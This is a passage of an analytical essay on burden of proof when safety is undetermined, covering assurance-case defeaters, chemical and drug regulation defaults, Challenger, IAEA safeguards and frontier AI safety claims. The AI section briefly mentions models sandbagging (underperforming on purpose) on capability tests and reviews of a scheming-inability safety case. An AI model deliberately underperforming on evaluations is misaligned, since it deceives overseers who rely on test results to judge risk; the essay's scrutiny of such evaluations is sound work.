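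The formula can also raise a maker's score when support is lost. If P(A) is 0.2 and the justification is certain, the score is 0.2. If the justification then fails completely, the score rises to 0.5. That is the wrong direction, although no sensible certifier would approve a product at 50%.

### Defeaters in Assurance 2.0

The DNV method builds on a framework that Bloomfield and Rushby introduced in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). Its main test is whether the argument is "indefeasible", meaning that no credible new information would change the conclusion.

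The idea of a defeater comes from philosophers' attempts to define knowledge. Rushby retells an example from Bertrand Russell in which Alice looks at a clock that reads two o'clock. It is two o'clock, but she doesn't know that the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief about the time is true and she has a reason for it, but she is right only by luck. "The clock has stopped" is a defeater, because learning it would remove her reason for the belief. A certifier who approves a safe product after reading a broken gauge is lucky in the same way.

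In Assurance 2.0, a claim is unsupported while it has an unresolved doubt, called a defeater, attached to it. If an investigation confirms the defeater, the engineers have to change the argument or the product, unless they can show that the remaining risk is negligible. If the investigation refutes it, they can keep it on file for later reviewers who have the same doubt. A defeater can have its own defeaters. For example, a report that a clock has stopped is defeated if the reporter was looking at a different clock.

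This gives critics a lot of power, and Rushby considers the objection that they could raise endless nuisance defeaters. He replies that a nearly complete case will already answer most of them, so engineers can dismiss them quickly. His reply is convincing for old objections, but less convincing for a new one that only an expensive test can answer. Another objection is that nobody can know they have thought of everything. Rushby accepts that, realistically, reviewers can only reach the point where they cannot imagine any information that would change the conclusion, so the result depends on how hard they have tried.

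### The dispute over confidence scores

Two sound arguments can rest on evidence of different strength, so many researchers have tried to calculate how much confidence a top claim deserves. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 methods for NASA and found examples in which nine of them gave implausible results. (Rushby and others have since written that all 12 did.)

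In six of the methods, good evidence could hide missing or contrary evidence. In one example with 21 hazards, the top claim scored 0.801 when the evidence about all of them was good. When the evidence about one hazard became very poor, the score fell only to 0.765. Graydon and Holloway then relabelled 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, and the score fell to 0.079.

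In another method, reducing confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 85% to 0.1% lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 89% to 86%. A third method used a questionnaire that gave credit for having information about staff competence, whatever that information showed, so two engineers with a well-documented history of incompetence could have received the top score.

Graydon and Holloway criticize the inventors of these methods for having hardly tested whether the scores were trustworthy. They don't blame probability theory. They conclude that nobody should rely on the methods to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

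In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) reply that their method avoids these problems because they calculate confidence only after an argument has passed the test of soundness. An argument with almost no evidence about one hazard would fail that test, so good evidence elsewhere couldn't hide the gap. This deals with the extreme examples, but in less extreme ones someone still has to decide how weak the support for a claim can be before the claim counts as unsupported.

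They have also stopped using their earlier arithmetic as a general method, because it always gave the top claim very low confidence. In the new method, the formula depends on how the subclaims are related. The table shows the results for three subclaims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

| Relation between the subclaims | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|
| All three must hold, and their dependence is unknown | At least 0.55 |
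| All three must hold, and they are independent | 0.61 |
| Each covers a separate, equal share of the concerns | 0.85 |
| Each independently addresses all the concerns | 0.997 |

The choice of formula can therefore matter more than the confidence in any subclaim. A low result is sometimes correct. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues (2025) considered a claim that a company would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The company would have to detect a new kind of cyberattack, update its safety case and then take the system offline. Multiplying the confidence in these stages (48%, 81% and 56%) gives about 22%. Bloomfield and Rushby agree with multiplying here because each stage depends on the ones before it.

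Their treatment of justifications is less convincing. They multiply confidence in the supporting argument by confidence in the justification, so 0.95 and 0.6 give 0.57. This is a reasonable lower limit, but treating it as a probability implies a 43% chance that the conclusion is false, when the evidence supports only 3%.

One of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples has a similar problem. Engineers are 95% confident from testing that a program has no unreachable code, and 90% confident from an automated analysis of the code. If the two methods are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. But the engineers are only 90% confident that the methods are different enough, and multiplying by that 90% lowers the result to about 89.5%. Adding favourable evidence has made the engineers less confident than they were from testing alone. Bloomfield and Rushby's own formula for overlapping evidence would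 give at least 95%.

Even a well-calculated confidence score can be hard to use. In *Certus*, Diemert and Weber (2025) ask why a certifier should accept 0.93 but not 0.92, and warn that non-experts may read 0.93 as a 7% chance that the system will fail. Their alternative lets engineers describe confidence in words such as "high" and "very low", and write visible rules for combining them. This makes misreading less likely, but one built-in rule takes an average, so strong evidence could still compensate for weak evidence.

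Bloomfield and Rushby attach little importance to the absolute values of the scores. They recommend using scores to compare arguments and to decide where more evidence would help most, which seems much safer than using a score to approve a product.

### A case with hundreds of claims

A large assurance case may have thousands of reasoning steps and pieces of evidence. Suppose a top claim depends on 300 smaller claims, and each has an independent 1% chance of staying undetermined. If none of them is false, the top claim will be undetermined about 95% of the time. Certifiers would soon ignore a rule that nearly always gave "undetermined" as the result.

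A safety argument can contain residual doubts, which are defeaters that engineers have examined and chosen to leave unresolved. Bloomfield and Rushby allow this only if the risk is small, considering both the chance that the engineers have misjudged the doubt and the worst possible consequences. They also limit how many minor doubts can accumulate. For warnings that an automated tool can't resolve and people must review by hand, "10 might be OK, but not 100". Trivial doubts, such as complaints about programming style, can remain in larger numbers.

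The logical assessment excludes residual doubts, so engineers could misuse the label "residual" to dismiss awkward gaps. To prevent this, they must have evidence that a doubt poses little risk before they call it residual. A doubt whose consequences nobody has assessed doesn't qualify. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects on these grounds to a safety case from Google DeepMind.

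Engineers can also use controlled assumptions. The drone's maker has no evidence about how well its model works in winds above 20 km/h, but it could add a wind sensor that makes the drone land when the wind approaches that speed. The case would then need evidence that the sensor works and that the drone can land in time.

The simplest solution is often to narrow the claim. The flight records and the proof already support the claim that the drone is stable in winds up to 20 km/h. A maker can also replace "the valve never fails" with "the valve fails on fewer than 1% of demands", which testing can support.

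A narrower claim may no longer meet the customer's need. In the crack-detection example, the evidence supports the claim that the tool matches experts who look at the same images. That may be enough for a company that already relies on experts to examine photographs, but not for one that wants to stop sending inspectors to the site.

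## Who bears the cost when regulators cannot decide

Giving one side the burden of proof amounts to choosing what happens by default when a product's safety is undetermined. Many laws make this choice, though usually not in those terms, and sometimes in a clause about deadlines.

In 1960, American drug law let a company start selling a new drug unless the FDA objected within 60 days. That year, a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, had no proof that the drug was harmful but thought the safety evidence was inadequate. She kept declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. By late 1961, doctors in West Germany and Australia had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, very few of them American. In 1962, Congress changed the law to require the FDA's explicit approval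 before a new drug can be sold.

In *Harmonizing Methods of Scientific Inference With the Precautionary Principle* (2004), Adelman sets out the usual argument for putting the burden on makers. Allowing a harmful product injures people, while banning a harmless one costs the industry money. Supporters consider the second outcome fairer because a financial loss spread over many people is easier to bear than an injury. The argument is weaker when the banned product would have prevented injuries, and Adelman accepts that overregulation sometimes does more harm than underregulation.

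### Chemicals that nobody has tested

The 2014 text of REACH, the European Union's chemicals regulation, has an article titled *No data, no market*. The regulation generally requires a company to register any substance it makes or imports in amounts of at least one tonne a year, and the company may not make or sell the substance in the EU until it has done so. Larger amounts require more evidence.

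The rule deals better with missing evidence than with unreliable evidence. The European Chemicals Agency first checks only that a registration is complete, without judging the quality of the studies. If the company hears no objection within three weeks, it can start production. The agency checks quality later, and only for some registrations. A company that has skipped a required study therefore stays off the market, while one with a poor study can start selling.

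Since 2016, US law has required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to decide whether a new chemical presents an unreasonable risk, is unlikely to present one, or can't be judged on the available information. In the last case, the EPA must restrict the chemical enough to protect people in the meantime. But when Congress first regulated industrial chemicals in 1976, it let about 62,000 existing ones stay on sale without any such decision.

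A chemical already in use could go unregulated for lack of data, just as it could if the data were reassuring. According to *Science and Decisions*, a 2009 report by a National Academy of Sciences expert committee, when EPA had too little data to estimate a chemical's toxicity, its programmes for air, drinking water and hazardous waste treated the chemical as if its risk needed no regulation. If the evidence about cancer was inadequate, EPA gave the chemical no cancer potency, which has the same effect in a risk calculation as a potency of zero.

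Suppose a factory uses a well-studied solvent that causes an estimated ten cancers per million people exposed. If the factory switches to an untested one, the estimate drops to zero, even if the new solvent is more harmful. The committee warned that this makes it impossible to tell whether such a switch improves health.

The committee proposed giving each untested chemical a range of possible toxicities, based on those of tested chemicals and including the possibility that it is harmless. The chemical's structure and results from short tests would then be used to narrow the range. But researchers may choose chemicals for long-term tests because they already suspect they are toxic, so the starting range could make untested chemicals look more dangerous than they are. The committee thought the full system would take 10 to 20 years to develop.

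### Lowering the limit when a study is missing

EPA has an explicit default for handling gaps in the evidence on chemicals that have some good studies. Its scientists often start with the highest dose that did no harm in an animal study, then divide it by several uncertainty factors, including one for those gaps. The result is the reference dose, a daily amount that people can probably take in for life without appreciable harm.

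EPA's 2010 assessment of the solvent 1,4-dioxane is an example. Rats showed no harm at 9.6 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. The agency divided this by 10 because people may be more sensitive than rats, and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. Nobody had studied the solvent's effects on reproduction over several generations, so the agency also divided by 3:

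9.6 ÷ (10 × 10 × 3) = 0.032

EPA rounded this to 0.03 milligrams per kilogram, or about 2 milligrams a day for a 70-kilogram adult. Without the extra factor, the figure would have been nearly 7. EPA had not found that dioxane harms reproduction. It lowered the reference dose because that question was undetermined. (The agency also considers dioxane likely to cause cancer, a risk it assesses separately.)

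When EPA has only a short animal study and needs to set a limit for lifelong exposure, it divides the limit by another factor, usually 10. According to the National Academy of Sciences committee, a comparison of short and long studies of 61 chemicals found that the harmless dose in the long study was typically about half that in the short one, and that a factor of 10 was large enough for about 98% of chemicals. A company that runs the missing study can therefore usually expect the limit to rise about fivefold, though for about one chemical in 50 it would fall. This gives the company, which is best placed to run the study, a good reason to do it.

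Better data can help in smaller ways too. Measurements of how quickly pregnant rats and pregnant women clear boron from their bodies reduced its total safety factor from 100 to 66, which raises the permitted dose by about half. Some environmentalists objected that EPA might start abandoning its safety factors based on a "scrap of evidence". The committee recommended replacing a default only when the alternative is clearly superior, and wanted EPA to say in advance what evidence would be enough.

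A regulator can end up setting aside a default in most cases. A 1996 law requires EPA to make pesticide limits ten times stricter to protect children unless it has evidence that a different factor is appropriate. In a review of 59 cases, the agency had found the full tenfold factor unnecessary in 48. The count alone isn't enough to tell whether the data were usually good or the agency was too easily satisfied.

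The system of factors fails when too much evidence is missing, because EPA sets no reference dose if the gaps call for a combined factor above 3,000. Suppose a chemical did no harm to animals at 30 milligrams per kilogram, and EPA divides this by 3,000 to get a reference dose of 0.01. If one more study were missing, there might be no reference dose, and the programmes the committee examined would then treat the chemical as not needing regulation. Under the three-outcome rule, losing evidence can never lead to acceptance, but here it could have much the same effect as acceptance.

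EPA also has defaults for how much of a chemical reaches workers and the environment. In November 2025 it published the values it assumes when a company's information about a new chemical is missing or unsubstantiated, according to AIHA's *Technical Guidance Summarizes Default Values in EPA Risk Assessments* (2025). One of these values is the amount of the chemical left in equipment before cleaning. A company can now look up the assumption and decide whether to take its own measurements.

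### The Challenger launch

NASA normally expected its contractors to show that a space shuttle was ready to fly, but on the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, ended up having to show that a shuttle was not ready.

Unusually cold weather was forecast for the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, and engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, worried about the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints. No shuttle had flown with O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C), so they recommended waiting until it was at least that warm. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. A joint failed during the launch, and all seven crew members died. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, that they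 had been expected to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe".

Their evidence about temperature looked weak partly because the discussion covered only flights with damaged O-rings. There had been seven of these, at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, so damage seemed to happen in both cool and warm weather. The Rogers Commission added the flights without damage:

| O-ring temperature | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
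|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 |

If temperature made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven with damage. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the Commission chose the dividing line after seeing the data. *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), a statistical study of the earlier flights, estimated that a launch at 31°F had at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic O-ring failure.

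The O-rings had no flight record at anything like that temperature. Under the normal burden of proof, that would have been enough to stop the launch without this analysis.

Later writers disagree about who was at fault. Edward Tufte, an expert on statistical graphics, argued in *Visual Explanations* (1997) that the engineers could have prevented the launch with a better chart. Boisjoly and three co-authors replied in 2002 that Tufte's chart mixed air temperatures with O-ring temperatures and relied on data the engineers didn't have that night. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that NASA and Thiokol had gradually come to accept O-ring damage as normal, and that the managers were asking for the numerical evidence their engineering culture always demanded. She rejects the popular story that they knowingly risked the crew's lives. She may be right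 about their motives, but when data are scarce, even a sincere demand for numbers puts the side that has to supply them at a disadvantage.

### What nuclear inspectors can conclude

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether countries are using nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Until 1991, its inspectors concentrated on the material and sites that governments had declared. That year they discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme elsewhere, so they had learned little about the rest of the country from its orderly declared sites.

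The IAEA now draws different conclusions depending on what it was able to check. The table shows the results it reported for the 190 states it inspected in 2024.

| Conclusion | States |
|---|---|
| All nuclear material in the country stayed in peaceful use | 75 |
| Declared material stayed in peaceful use, and checks for undeclared material were continuing | 61 |
| Declared material stayed in peaceful use, but the state had not accepted the additional protocol | 31 |
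| Items under narrower agreements stayed in peaceful use, or left the system as agreed | 8 |
| No conclusion | 15 |

The additional protocol is an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Even with that access, the strongest conclusion they can support rests on a null result. The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) reached that conclusion for 74 states, in wording that begins with "no indication" of diversion. Those words carry weight because of what the agency must do first. It has to evaluate all the relevant information about a state and deal with any anomalies, according to the IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions*.

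The agency reached no conclusion for 15 states because their outdated agreements, meant for countries with little or no nuclear material, limit what it can check, not because the states were under suspicion.

Ukraine also did not receive the strongest conclusion for 2025, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). Conditions outside its control, during Russia's war against it, kept inspectors from verifying some of its material. The agency found nothing that raised concern about weapons, and Ukraine was cooperating. The agency was still right to withhold the conclusion, because some of the material remained unverified even though Ukraine had a good reason for the gap.

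Israel and the United States bombed several of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has since kept inspectors out of nearly all its facilities. In June 2026, Iran had 22 declared facilities, and inspectors had recently visited only the three units of the Bushehr power station, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Just before the bombing, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. The agency can't say how much is left or where it is.

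In January 2026, the IAEA told Iran that without reports and access, it would be unable to conclude that no nuclear material had been diverted. It did not say that Iran had diverted any. The agency's governing board had made a similar distinction in June 2025, the day before the bombing of Iran began. It found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate, and separately that the agency could not verify that there had been no diversion.

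*Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the agency still didn't know exactly where a declared enrichment plant at Isfahan was, or whether it contained nuclear material. Inspectors had been due to visit the plant on the day the bombing started.

Iranian officials argued in 2025 that the absence of any evidence of diversion confirmed that their programme was peaceful. That absence would carry some weight after thorough inspections, but very little without them. Critics can also treat Iran's refusal of access as a sign that it has something to hide, though the refusal may have an innocent explanation. Iran says that inspections can't resume under the threat of further attacks, and it worries that others could exploit information about its sites. Fear of another attack might explain the refusal, but damage alone doesn't,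 because ten of the facilities that inspectors can't enter escaped the June 2025 attacks.

The agency does not issue a certificate that it could withhold, so governments decide what to do while the question is open. They can negotiate, impose sanctions or go to war, and responding too mildly or too forcefully could be disastrous.

### What strict defaults cost

Keeping every product of undetermined safety off the market can do a lot of harm. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that fund faster reviews by the FDA. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access to drugs under this system had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs that later proved unsafe at no more than about 56,000 years. These figures are good evidence that slow reviews do harm. They are weaker evidence that demanding strong evidence does harm,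 because a regulator can speed up reviews by hiring more staff, without lowering its standards.

Under the usual statistical standard, a drug that doesn't work has a 2.5% chance of passing its trial. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019) calculates what that chance should be for different diseases by weighing the harm from approving a useless drug against the harm from rejecting a good one. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and was assumed to have no effective treatment, the best threshold was 24% to 28%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was 1.2% to 1.5%. On these estimates, the 2.5% standard is much too strict for pancreatic cancer drugs and a little too lenient for prostate cancer drugs.

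#### Harm from the older product

Blocking a product can keep a more dangerous one in use. Suppose a new solvent has an 80% chance of being harmless and a 20% chance of causing 50 injuries a year, or ten expected injuries a year. If people would otherwise use nothing dangerous, blocking it prevents those ten. But if it would replace a solvent that causes 30 injuries a year, blocking it results in 20 more expected injuries a year.

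Regulators often use different defaults for old and new products. In 2019 the FDA reviewed the 16 active ingredients in its sunscreen rules. It proposed to classify two as safe and effective and two as not, and found that it had too little safety data on the other 12. Those 12 stayed on sale, while newer ingredients that Europeans had used for years stayed off the American market because their makers hadn't supplied the data that the FDA wanted. American customers had to choose among older ingredients, most of which also lacked sufficient safety data.

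Requiring studies before approval gives established companies an advantage, since their products are already on sale and their rivals have to pay for the studies. Strict rules may also reduce the number of rivals. The economist Sam Peltzman reported in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year had fallen by more than half after a 1962 law required manufacturers to prove that their drugs worked. Economists still dispute how much of that fall the law caused.

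Regulators have good reasons to treat old products somewhat differently. Years of use provide some evidence, and withdrawing a product can disrupt the lives of people who depend on it. But while people would quickly notice if a sunscreen caused burns, they might never link it to cancer decades later if it slightly raised their risk.

#### Proving a negative

Manufacturers also object that nobody can prove a chemical will never harm anyone. A proof of safety doesn't require that, because it only has to show that any harm is below a set margin. Adelman recommends this kind of test for chemicals, and an inconclusive result would leave the chemical presumed harmful.

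Somebody has to choose the margin, and there is no objective way to do it. Adelman sees this as an advantage over the conventional 5% standard for statistical significance, which is just as arbitrary but easier to mistake for science. The objection remains serious when the margin is so small that no affordable study could meet it. It also applies to claims without a numerical margin. For example, inspectors can't search every building in a country for undeclared uranium, so the IAEA settles for a completed evaluation that found no indication of any.

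### Starting small

Regulators can reduce the harm from both defaults by allowing limited use of a product while evidence accumulates. They may restrict who can use it, where, or for how long. The EPA does this with new chemicals, and some AI developers add safeguards before they know whether a model needs them.

Utah started a pilot of this kind in October 2026. It lets an AI system from a company called Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that people put on their skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of checks by physicians:

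1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient gets it.
2. Up to the 500th patient, physicians review the decisions afterwards.
3. After that, they check a sample each week.

Some coverage makes the state's verdict sound firmer than it is. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) accurately refers to a state authorization. But the state's contract with the company, Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), describes itself as "a grant of regulatory mitigation only" and says that Utah is not endorsing or approving the company's use of AI. The state has relaxed some of its rules for 12 months, and people who suffer physical harm can still sue under the laws it has not relaxed. In effect, Utah has not reached a verdict and allows limited use by default.

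The rule of three gives a rough idea of how much the early stages could show. If physicians find no serious mistakes in the first 100 patients, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3%. If they find none in the first 500, it is about 0.6%. A system that made a serious mistake with one patient in 200 would have about a 61% chance of getting through the first stage without one, but only about an 8% chance of getting through 500 patients without one.

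These figures assume that the physicians would notice every serious mistake. A physician who approves hundreds of sensible prescriptions in a row may stop reading them carefully. The state could check for this by occasionally slipping in a prescription that is clearly wrong. The second stage is also riskier than the first, because a patient may already have used the treatment before a physician reviews it. The added risk seems reasonable for a short list of acne creams, but the same schedule would be hard to defend for heart drugs.

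### Does the missing evidence ever arrive?

Conditional approval works only if somebody eventually supplies the evidence. The FDA's accelerated approval programme, which began in 1992, has the longest record. It allows a company to sell a drug for a serious disease on the basis of an early sign of benefit, such as shrinking tumours. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients live longer or better.

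In 2018, FDA staff reviewed the first 25 years of accelerated approvals for cancer drugs, which covered 93 uses. Companies had confirmed the benefit to the FDA's satisfaction for 51, usually within a few years, and the approvals for five had ended. The other 37 were still unconfirmed, although many were recent.

*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (2024) avoids most of that problem by looking at 46 uses approved at least five years earlier. By 2023, 29 had received regular approval, ten had lost their approval and only seven were still unresolved. The programme was meant to produce evidence that patients lived longer or better, but confirmatory trials had shown this for only 20 of the 46. The FDA must therefore have given regular approval to at least nine on weaker evidence, such as another trial that measured tumours.

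The evidence can also be very late. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department counted 104 accelerated approvals with unfinished confirmatory trials, and the trials for 35 of them were past their planned completion dates. Public health insurance programmes spent more than $18 billion in four years on drugs with overdue trials.

In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births. A larger confirmatory trial, published in 2019, found no benefit. The company resisted withdrawal, and the drug stayed on the market by default until the FDA removed it in 2023, twelve years after approving it.

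The EPA can let a company sell a pesticide on the condition that it submits certain studies later. In 2013 the US Government Accountability Office found that the EPA had no reliable system for tracking whether companies had submitted those studies on time.

Once a drug is on sale under accelerated approval, its maker has a reason to delay the confirmatory trial, since a failed trial could end sales. Patients also have less reason to join a trial that might give them a placebo when their doctor can prescribe the drug. In late 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before the agency grants accelerated approval, and made it easier to remove drugs whose trials fail. Recruiting patients before the drug goes on sale solves part of the problem, but a slow trial can still leave an ineffective drug on the market for years.

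An expiry date puts more pressure on the company. An accelerated approval stays in force until somebody ends it, so the burden in the Makena dispute fell on the FDA. Nolla's agreement with Utah ends after 12 months unless the parties extend it, so the company will need to give the state a reason to agree if it wants its AI to keep prescribing. Utah would remove that pressure if it extended the agreement without asking what the physicians found.

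## Safety claims about advanced AI models

Companies that build advanced AI models often defend a release with a capability claim, namely that the model cannot do a particular dangerous thing, such as help an amateur make a biological weapon or carry out AI research without people. If a model can't do something, it matters less who asks it to or whether its training left it inclined to try. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* points out that a claim of inability also avoids the harder problem of showing that the model will reliably behave as intended.

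Developers usually support a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability by giving it related tasks and recording its failures. A failure is good evidence only if a model with the ability would probably have passed. A capable model might fail because the testers wrote poor instructions, withheld tools that real users have, or tested a version trained to refuse. It might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

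A model's failure on a test is most informative when the test covers an easy but necessary part of a dangerous task. A model that can't answer basic questions about laboratory work can't guide a beginner through a difficult experiment, but one that answers them all may still be unable to do so. Once a model passes such tests, developers can no longer use them to rule out the dangerous ability, even though no one has yet shown that the model has it.

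METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI systems, gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 (METR, 2026). The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR couldn't put an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

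METR's estimate for an earlier version, Claude Mythos Preview, had a wide range. METR measured tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and estimated the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. This was at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The result therefore leaves open whether the model would succeed half the time at a dangerous project that takes a person 40 hours. The problem has since got worse. The full title of a November report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

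### Stricter safeguards as a precaution

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though it said it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy required the stricter safeguards unless Anthropic had shown that a model was far enough below a certain level of ability. Anthropic had shown this for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7.

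The safeguards included classifiers, programs that check questions and answers and block dangerous ones, and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model. One control limited how fast data could leave Anthropic's systems, so that a file as large as a model would take a long time to steal. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers would sometimes block harmless questions, but expected computing costs to rise only moderately.

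This way of handling an undetermined verdict had fairly minor drawbacks, because customers could use the model while Anthropic kept studying it, and the company could relax the safeguards if it later showed that they were unnecessary. Anthropic couldn't settle whether Opus 4's capabilities required these safeguards, but it concluded that they didn't require the next level of protection.

### The zone of ambiguity

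By February 2026, more testing had not clarified how much biological risk Anthropic's models posed. Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now passed most of the biology tests that are quick and easy to run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to argue strongly that it was high either. The company called this a "zone of ambiguity".

It had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

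Hong and colleagues published a trial of this kind in the same month, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with help from AI models or with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed a core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

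That result does not rule out a large effect. With about 76 people in each group, the 95% interval for the difference in success rates runs from roughly 10 percentage points lower with AI to 7 points higher. Because so few people succeeded without AI, a 7-point increase would double the success rate. A trial of this size would detect a doubling only about one time in four.

Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of the individual tasks, which more people completed. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This interval is too wide for a company to prove that AI raises success by less than half, or for a critic to prove that it raises success at all. The analysis also deserves less weight because the researchers chose it after the trial. A more precise estimate would still have applied only to the models of mid-2025,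 which stronger ones had replaced by the time the paper appeared.

### Anthropic changes its policy

Anthropic restructured its policy in the same February announcement. It gave three reasons:

- Ambiguous test results made a weak public case for action by governments and other companies.
- American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and away from regulation.
- The safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to put in place. A RAND report had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

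Under the old policy, these problems would have given an undetermined verdict serious consequences. If Anthropic couldn't show that a future model was below the next level, and couldn't provide that level's safeguards, it would have had to hold the model back. The company could have kept the structure and written easier safeguards, but it thought that would undermine the policy's purpose.

The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also introduces public safety goals, which the company will grade itself on but which are not hard commitments. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that sets out its models' abilities, its safeguards and its view of the remaining risk. Outside experts must review the report in some circumstances.

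The policy advocate Nathan Calvin objects that Anthropic has abandoned its commitments to slow down or stop on its own when it can't give enough assurance about the risks. In the exchange that followed, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

Anthropic's third reason is serious, because a company that stops alone may fall behind less careful rivals. But ambiguous evidence is a poor reason to loosen a default, since a default exists to settle what happens when the evidence is ambiguous. Outsiders can't rely much on a default that the company can change once it becomes expensive. Anthropic can still choose to be cautious, and both it and OpenAI have since reported slowing some of their training to improve safety (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be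 transparent*).

### How others treat an uncertain threshold

OpenAI made a similar precautionary decision in July 2025, when it launched a version of ChatGPT that could carry out tasks on a computer. It had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards for models that can. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had also begun to use safety cases. A model must now pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. Requiring an argument that the model is safe puts the burden of proof on the developer, although here the developer also sets the standard.

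Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below the levels of ability it considers dangerous. If a model stays under the alert threshold, the company assumes that any model it develops before the next round of tests will stay under the dangerous level. When Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025, DeepMind sped up its work on safeguards but did not conclude that the model had reached the dangerous level.

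An alert threshold is set below the capability level of concern, much like a factory inspector's guard band. The gap must allow for test errors and for how much models improve between tests. A gap that was wide enough in 2025 may be too narrow if progress speeds up.

Under the European Union's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, a company that signs may go ahead with a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. A company that cannot tell whether they are acceptable may not go ahead. It must also leave a safety margin for uncertainties, including the chance that its tests failed to reveal the model's full abilities. But each company defines for itself what level of risk is acceptable, and a lenient definition can make the rule much less strict.

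### The survey of 16 employees

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) examined one of Anthropic's arguments about inability in detail. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating scientific research was very low. The model scored too close to the maximum on most of the relevant tests for them to reveal its limits, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own employees.

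The key threshold was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met this threshold, though five had at first answered differently. After contacting those five, Anthropic explained that they had either been thinking of another threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

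One of the five never answered the question directly. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the response as a "no". METR said Anthropic had miscounted a missing response as a negative one. If the response is treated as missing, either none or one of the 16 thought the model met the threshold. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

The follow-up conversations are a bigger problem than the missing answer. Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied more risk, but some employees who had answered "unlikely" might also have changed their minds if asked. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

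Even 16 clear answers could not have supported the conclusion, because the lowest option on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would both have ticked that box, but only the first would agree that the risk is very low. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

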